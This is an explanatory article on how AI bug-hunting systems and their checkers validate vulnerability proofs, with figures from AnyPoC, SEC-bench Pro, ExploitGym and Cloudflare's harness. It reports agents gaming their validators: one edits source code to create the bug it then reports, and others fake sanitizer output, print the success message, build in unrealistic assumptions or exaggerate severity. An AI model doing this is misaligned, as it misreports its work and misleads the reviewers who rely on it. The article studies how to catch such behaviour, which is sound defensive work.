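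In a scan of real packages, VulnSage produced 672 proofs that passed its checks. Chen and colleagues classed only 183 of them, or 27%, as showing actual vulnerabilities. The share depended heavily on the type of bug.

| Type of bug | Accepted proofs | Actual vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype pollution (JavaScript) | 59 | 59 | 100% |
| Code injection (JavaScript) | 29 | 25 | 86% |
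| Command injection (Java) | 66 | 19 | 29% |
| Command injection (JavaScript) | 235 | 58 | 25% |
| JNDI injection (Java) | 87 | 15 | 17% |
| Path traversal (JavaScript) | 196 | 7 | 4% |

Cheating is unlikely to explain most of the difference. The researchers count an accepted proof as a vulnerability only if the behaviour it demonstrates is both exploitable and unintended. Prototype pollution changes a template that almost all objects in a JavaScript program share, and very few libraries are meant to let their input do that. The path traversal test checks whether the library can read a certain file, and many libraries are meant to read whatever file the caller names.

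### Intended behaviour and bugs without a signal

A planted secret has the same limitation. Dolan-Gavitt points out that many web applications for home storage devices deliberately let their users read any file on the server. An agent that fetches the secret through such an application has used an intended feature, not found a vulnerability. A harder secret or a cleaner copy would not prevent this, because the file access is real. The validator needs information about what the developers meant to allow, which is not always documented.

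Maintainers and attackers can also disagree about what matters. Shakevsky and colleagues note that some projects have dismissed reports as out of scope while attackers were exploiting the same behaviour. The researchers use a language model to write a threat model for each project and rank findings by it, so this part of the decision again depends on a language model's judgement.

Other bugs leave no standard effect to look for. For example, some sites let a user open another customer's invoice by changing a number in the web address, and the server returns an ordinary page with no sign that the access was wrong. For some of these cases, XBOW has a person plant secrets in private profile fields, hidden records and administrator pages. With secrets planted by hand, its agent found a way around the access rules of Redmine, a project management system.

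This works for bugs that reveal information, as long as the person knows which information is private. It does not help with bugs that let an attacker change something. If a customer can apply the same discount twice, there is no secret to recover and nothing crashes. A validator can confirm that the price fell twice, but whether that is a bug depends on the shop's rules.

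## Second agents and human reviewers as judges

When a reported bug depends on unwritten rules, such as a shop's policy on using a discount twice, a person or a second language model has to judge the report by reading the code and the evidence.

In August 2025, Dolan-Gavitt argued against asking a model whether a vulnerability was real, because doing so produced very high rates of false positives. XBOW's agents instead had to supply evidence, which ordinary code then checked. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that XBOW's tool topped HackerOne's US leaderboard with 285 reported vulnerabilities, and that Dolan-Gavitt credited this way of checking for the result. But he said the situation might change, because Google and OpenAI had just won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that verified their own work.

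According to Ciccone (2026), in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?*, most of XBOW's checks are still deterministic, but it now judges complex business-logic flaws, such as the repeated discount, against a generated threat model.

Other bugs have effects that a program could measure but a general validator would not check for. Zhao and colleagues found a bug in Firefox's JavaScript engine that made optimised code fail every time, so the browser fell back to a slower method. The results were still correct and no error appeared, so a sanitizer would not have detected the bug. AnyPoC proved it with a small test that measured running time.

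### How AnyPoC's checker works

AnyPoC uses three agents. An analyzer compares the bug report with the source code, a generator writes and runs a proof, and a checker decides whether to accept it. The checker works as follows:

1. It receives the bug report, the proof and the generator's logs, but not the generator's reasoning.
2. It states what signal the bug should produce, such as a sanitizer report or a difference between two runs.
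3. It copies the proof into a fresh workspace, runs it there and collects new logs.
4. It looks for the expected signal in the new logs, with instructions to trust its own results over the generator's.
5. It judges whether a real user or attacker could cause the same failure through normal use.

According to the bug report in one published run, a program shortened a 64-bit number to 32 bits, which could cause an overflow. The checker decided that a real overflow should trigger a sanitizer for undefined behaviour. It ran the proof in several settings, saw no sanitizer error, and rejected the proof.

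The checker doesn't see the generator's reasoning because that reasoning could bias its judgement. If the generator had wrongly concluded that exit code 1 meant a crash, a checker that read the whole conversation might accept the same argument. The checker can still read the bug report and any comments in the proof's code.

### What a persuasive false proof could exploit

Arguments can't change what fixed code accepts, but it will accept anything that satisfies its rule. XBOW's validator, for example, accepted the console message "666". A model can detect that a proof satisfies the rule for the wrong reason, but it can also get this wrong, and a convincing explanation makes that more likely.

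| False proof | Fixed code | AnyPoC's checker |
|---|---|---|
| Includes an invented sanitizer report | Ignores the report if it runs the proof itself | Should find no such report in its own logs |
| Prints the phrase that signals success | Accepts it if the phrase is the rule | Can read the script and reject it |
| Needs an unrealistic set-up | Accepts it unless a rule forbids the set-up | Can reject it, or believe an argument that the set-up is realistic |
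| Misdescribes how the bug should appear | Is unaffected | May look for the wrong signal |

The last row describes a weakness in the checker's second step, which is that the checker reads the generator's evidence before it states the expected signal. Suppose the proof for the picture reader names a missing file, and the bug report says that the overflow shows up as an abnormal exit. If the checker adopts that signal, its own run will exit abnormally because the file is missing, and it will accept the proof even though it followed every instruction. Choosing the signal before seeing the proof would be safer, but a misleading bug report could still cause the same mistake.

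*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that a candidate report can bias the model judging it. In the system it describes, a coding agent writes and runs a proof where possible, and the final report lists any unresolved conditions.

A fresh workspace also doesn't guarantee a fresh target, because the proof's files may include the agent's own altered build.

*SmartPoC* (2025) combines the two approaches for smart contracts. A model inserts checks into the test, but the verdict depends on what happens when the test runs. Experts agreed with more than 98% of the system's confirmations on each of two datasets. A model-written check can still test the wrong thing, as CVE-Genie's first verifier for sqlparse did. A proof might also pass by redefining one of the contract's key functions, so the system screens proofs with fixed rules before running them. Subtle changes may still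 escape this screening.

### How many false reports AnyPoC rejected

Zhao and colleagues tested AnyPoC on the same 192 bug reports they had given to ordinary coding agents, using the same models.

| Result | With Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | With Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| False reports rejected by the agent alone | 4 of 96 | 14 of 96 |
| False reports rejected by AnyPoC | 82 of 96 (85%) | 92 of 96 (96%) |
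| Increase in valid proofs for true reports | 44% | 30% |

AnyPoC cost about twice as much per report as the agents alone.

AnyPoC had already rejected half of the false reports once, which could have inflated its score. Of the other 48, the Claude version rejected 40 (83%) and the Codex version 47 (98%). Subtracting these from the totals gives 42 and 45 rejections in the half AnyPoC had rejected before. The results are similar for both halves, so the selection does not seem to have inflated the score much.

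An AnyPoC proof is also better evidence than one from an ordinary agent. The Claude version produced 82 proofs across all 192 reports. Fourteen of these were for false reports, so 68 must have been for true ones. The existence of a proof therefore multiplies the odds that a report is true by

(68/96) / (14/96) ≈ 4.9

The factor was 1.02 for Claude Code alone. The Claude version left 28 true reports without a proof but produced more valid proofs than Claude Code alone.

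### Which agent rejected the false reports

The two versions of AnyPoC rejected an average of 87 false reports. The analyzer made 71.8% of these rejections from the source code, the generator made 20.7% while trying to write a proof, and the checker made 7.5%.

The checker's share looks small partly because it works last. Of the 96 false reports, an average of 62.5 stopped at the analyzer and 18 at the generator, which left 15.5 for the checker. It rejected 6.5, or about 42%, and let 9 through. The reports that reached the checker were probably the hardest cases, since two agents had already failed to reject them, but a checker that passes more than half of the false proofs it receives is not a reliable last defence.

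The experiment counted where each report stopped but did not test the system with each agent removed in turn. Without the analyzer, the checker would have received more false reports, including ones that are easier to spot, and might have caught many of them. The Codex version rejected more reports at the analysis stage than the Claude version, which saved money but also discarded more true reports.

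The checker only accepts or rejects what the generator produces, so the increase in valid proofs must have other causes. One is probably AnyPoC's store of notes on how to build, debug and test each project. In a separate experiment with the analyzer switched off, the generator produced valid proofs for 65 of the 96 true reports with these notes and 56 without them. The notes also reduced the average cost per report from $5.02 to $4.67.

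### A model judge compared with fixed rules

AnyPoC's results do not show whether a model judges the same evidence better than a fixed rule, but *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two directly. Its benchmark has 344 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. The grader runs each proof on the vulnerable version of the target, a version with the official fix, and the latest release. A language model then reads the proof, the output of all three runs, and a description of the expected bug.

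The researchers compared this judge with two fixed rules. One accepted any crash of the vulnerable version, and the other also required the fixed version to exit cleanly. The totals below cover six combinations of agent and model, and the last two columns are calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Judge | Accepted | Wrongly accepted | Real successes missed | Precision | Share of real successes accepted |
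|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 581 | 117 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Crash before the fix, clean exit after it | 289 | 29 | 204 | 90% | 56% |
| Model reading all three runs | 455 | 4 | 13 | 99% | 97% |

The stricter before-and-after rule missed 204 of 464 successes, often for reasons unrelated to the proof. In one Linux case, a proof caused the right memory error in the right function, but the officially fixed version still reported the same type of error there. In a third run, the latest version rejected the input cleanly. The rule rejected this proof, while the judge could use the third run and the location of the error.

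Lee and colleagues also tried a looser rule that required a clean exit from either the fixed or the latest version. It wrongly accepted 61 runs. An unrelated crash can also disappear in a later release, so a third run alone does not identify the bug.

The judge's score depends on the researchers' decisions about which proofs were valid. They inspected every proof the judge had verified, and every rejected proof that had crashed the vulnerable version. This should catch most wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, but the researchers were checking existing verdicts, which may have influenced them. The judge's task was easier than judging a new bug, because it had a description of the expected error and a fixed version to compare with the vulnerable one.

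The judge also relied on fixed code to run each proof under the right conditions. In an earlier evaluation, the grader ran every Linux proof as root, the account with full control of the machine. The researchers later replayed the successful proofs as an ordinary user. Of GPT-5.5's 73 successes on bugs that an ordinary user should be able to trigger, 49 no longer worked. The final grader therefore runs each proof with the privileges that its bug assumes.

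### Whether an exploit used the intended bug

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 known vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers it. The agent had to turn the bug into an attack that ran code without permission and captured a random secret. Ordinary code checked the secret. A second agent then read the full record of the run and the attack's files to determine whether the attack used the intended bug.

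Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 secrets, and the judge credited 157 of them to the intended bug. For GPT-5.5, the judge credited 120 of 210. Many of the rejected attacks were still real. Agents often found a more powerful flaw near the one they had been given, and a few concluded that the original could not be exploited and searched elsewhere. Capturing the secret had already shown unauthorised access, so the judge mainly determined which vulnerability got the credit.

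Two of the researchers labelled a sample of runs by hand to test the judges. Of the 58 they could classify, 30 had used the intended bug and 28 had not. A judge based on GPT-5.5 matched their labels on all 58, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched on 56. In both of its errors, the Claude judge accepted an attack on an unrelated bug.

For most experiments, both judges reviewed each captured secret, and people settled any disagreement. The judges agreed on 294 of 313 runs, leaving 19 for people to decide. This saves a lot of human review but cannot catch an error that both judges make. Anthropic's experiments, including those with Mythos Preview, used only the Claude judge. If it wrongly accepted unrelated bugs as often as it did in the sample (2 in 28), about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, though two errors are too few for a good estimate.

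### An automated evaluator for smart-contract proofs

In *Proof, not prose* (2025), Daejun Park replaced a human reviewer with a model. At first, a coding agent wrote proofs for smart-contract vulnerabilities and a person checked them for invalid assumptions. Some proofs gave the attacker a privileged role or created tokens from nothing. Others counted an attack as successful if the attacker's profit was at least zero, a test that an attacker who does nothing would pass. The reviewer usually got a valid proof within a few rounds, but could not keep up with hundreds of findings.

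In the automated version, a first agent filters out findings that would not let an attacker steal funds. A second agent writes a proof, ordinary software runs it, and a third agent repairs simple errors such as a missing import. An evaluator then accepts the proof or explains what is wrong. The evaluator starts each review with no memory of earlier rounds, so it is less likely to stick to its first opinion. The agent writing the proof keeps its history so that it can learn from the feedback. By default, the evaluator and the writer use models from different companies, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

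Park tested the system on 25 critical findings from public audits. The first agent removed 13, and a manual review confirmed that none of them involved stealing funds. The system produced valid proofs for the other 12, five on the first attempt and seven after one round of feedback. Every proof worked on the vulnerable code and failed on the patched code. Each proof attempt cost about $0.68.

Park calls the quality of the evaluator the decisive factor. The test shows that an automated reviewer can help turn a correct report into a working proof. But it doesn't show how often the evaluator would accept a proof of a bug that does not exist, because all 25 findings were real vulnerabilities that auditors had already reported.

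### When every reviewer makes the same mistake

Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search of the encryption library OpenSSL with more than 80 agents. Ten of them reviewed a suspected "padding oracle", and all confirmed it. In this kind of flaw, a program responds differently depending on whether an altered message decrypts to correctly formatted data. An attacker who sends enough altered messages can use the difference to decrypt the original.

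The reviewers had assumed that correct formatting meant the program had recovered the real key. This is true only of the original message. An altered message with correct formatting produces a wrong key, which fails a later check, so the response is the same as for bad formatting. Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. Both wrong-key cases returned identical values, so an attacker had no difference to exploit.

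Ten independent reviewers would rarely all be wrong by chance. If each had a 30% chance of accepting this false bug, the probability that all ten would do so is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

They more likely shared an assumption that made the error probable for all of them. Agarwal therefore requires a test run before disclosure and adds a critic from a different model family. Across the campaigns, this critic rejected about five candidates that had survived the earlier reviews. Agarwal did not test each safeguard separately, so it is uncertain how much the critic contributed to the overall results.

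Running a test isn't always enough to confirm a bug either. One of Agarwal's proofs was supposed to detect a leak in the encryption library wolfSSL, but it detected a value it had computed itself. Re-running it would give the same result, so a reviewer would have to read the proof to find the mistake.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare also relies on disagreement between models. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a second agent that tries to disprove each finding. This agent uses a different prompt and a different model from the agent that found the bug, and it cannot file findings of its own. Cloudflare found this setup far more effective than telling one agent to be careful.

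Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a bug-hunting agent that sometimes edits the source code to make its attack work, then reports the bug it created. Every confirmed finding must therefore include a test that runs on the original code. Before filing a finding, the agent must also state who the attacker is and which security boundary the bug crosses. Ordinary code then checks that the files it cites exist, before a second agent tries to disprove the finding. A separate triage system, which runs on a different model, later judges whether the bug matters in the company's live services.

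About 12,057 of 20,799 candidates survived validation, and findings from another source brought the total to 13,841. The triage system removed 5,442 of these as duplicates and 1,154 as misdirected or low-risk, leaving 7,245 for engineers. The share of candidates rejected at the first validation fell from 40% to 11%. Cloudflare attributes this to giving the agents better background information, but a more lenient validator would produce the same drop. The company does not say how many of the surviving findings turned out to be false.

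### Why people still make the final decision

At the Ethereum Foundation, agents may suggest candidate findings, but a person decides which are real, which are duplicates, and what to disclose and when. According to Baxevanis, a candidate becomes a finding only when it has a self-contained proof that reproduces the failure in the real code and runs for someone who did not write it. Each candidate must also name an entry point an attacker can reach, the property that should hold, how it might fail, and the observation that would prove the failure.

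Candidates that pass go through two more checks. The first is whether a real attacker could reach the bug in a normal configuration, and the second is how the attack's cost to the attacker compares with its cost to the network. Both depend on how people use the software, which a successful re-run does not show.

Baxevanis gives several reasons not to leave these decisions to agents. Agents exaggerate the severity of bugs, and their success on one task does not predict success on the next. They also write a worthless proof as quickly and confidently as a good one. Mistakes are more serious when they lead to disclosure, because a team cannot take back a public report.

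People can also correct agents that reject real bugs. In Agarwal's work on the colour-management library lcms2, reviewing agents unanimously dismissed an integer overflow because triggering it seemed to require 174 MB of data, which an attacker had no plausible way to deliver. The human operator overrode them, and an agent with different instructions found a 4.8 KB trigger. The bug later received an entry in the public vulnerability catalogue.

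Human review takes a lot of time, even with a good filter. In the AnyPoC bug-finding campaign, three authors triaged roughly 2,700 candidate reports, which would take hundreds of hours at the Chrome team's former pace. The campaign found 121 new bugs. Developers confirmed 108 of them, fixed 92, and adopted 46 of the proofs of concept as permanent tests.

AnyPoC's test results suggest how much reading a filter could save. Suppose 4.5% of 2,700 reports describe real new bugs, and the Claude version handles them as it handled the test set. It would produce proofs for about 86 true reports and 376 false ones. People would read about 460 proofs instead of 2,700 reports, but only 19% of the proofs would come from true reports. The Codex version accepted fewer false reports, which would raise that share to at least 40%. These estimates are rough because the test's false reports may not be typical.

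Teams can save more time by ranking the reports and having experts read only the most promising. Baxevanis cites an Anthropic project in which an agent produced about a thousand reports. Ranking and expert review narrowed these to a top group, of which about 86% were correct. But real bugs ranked lower may never reach a person.
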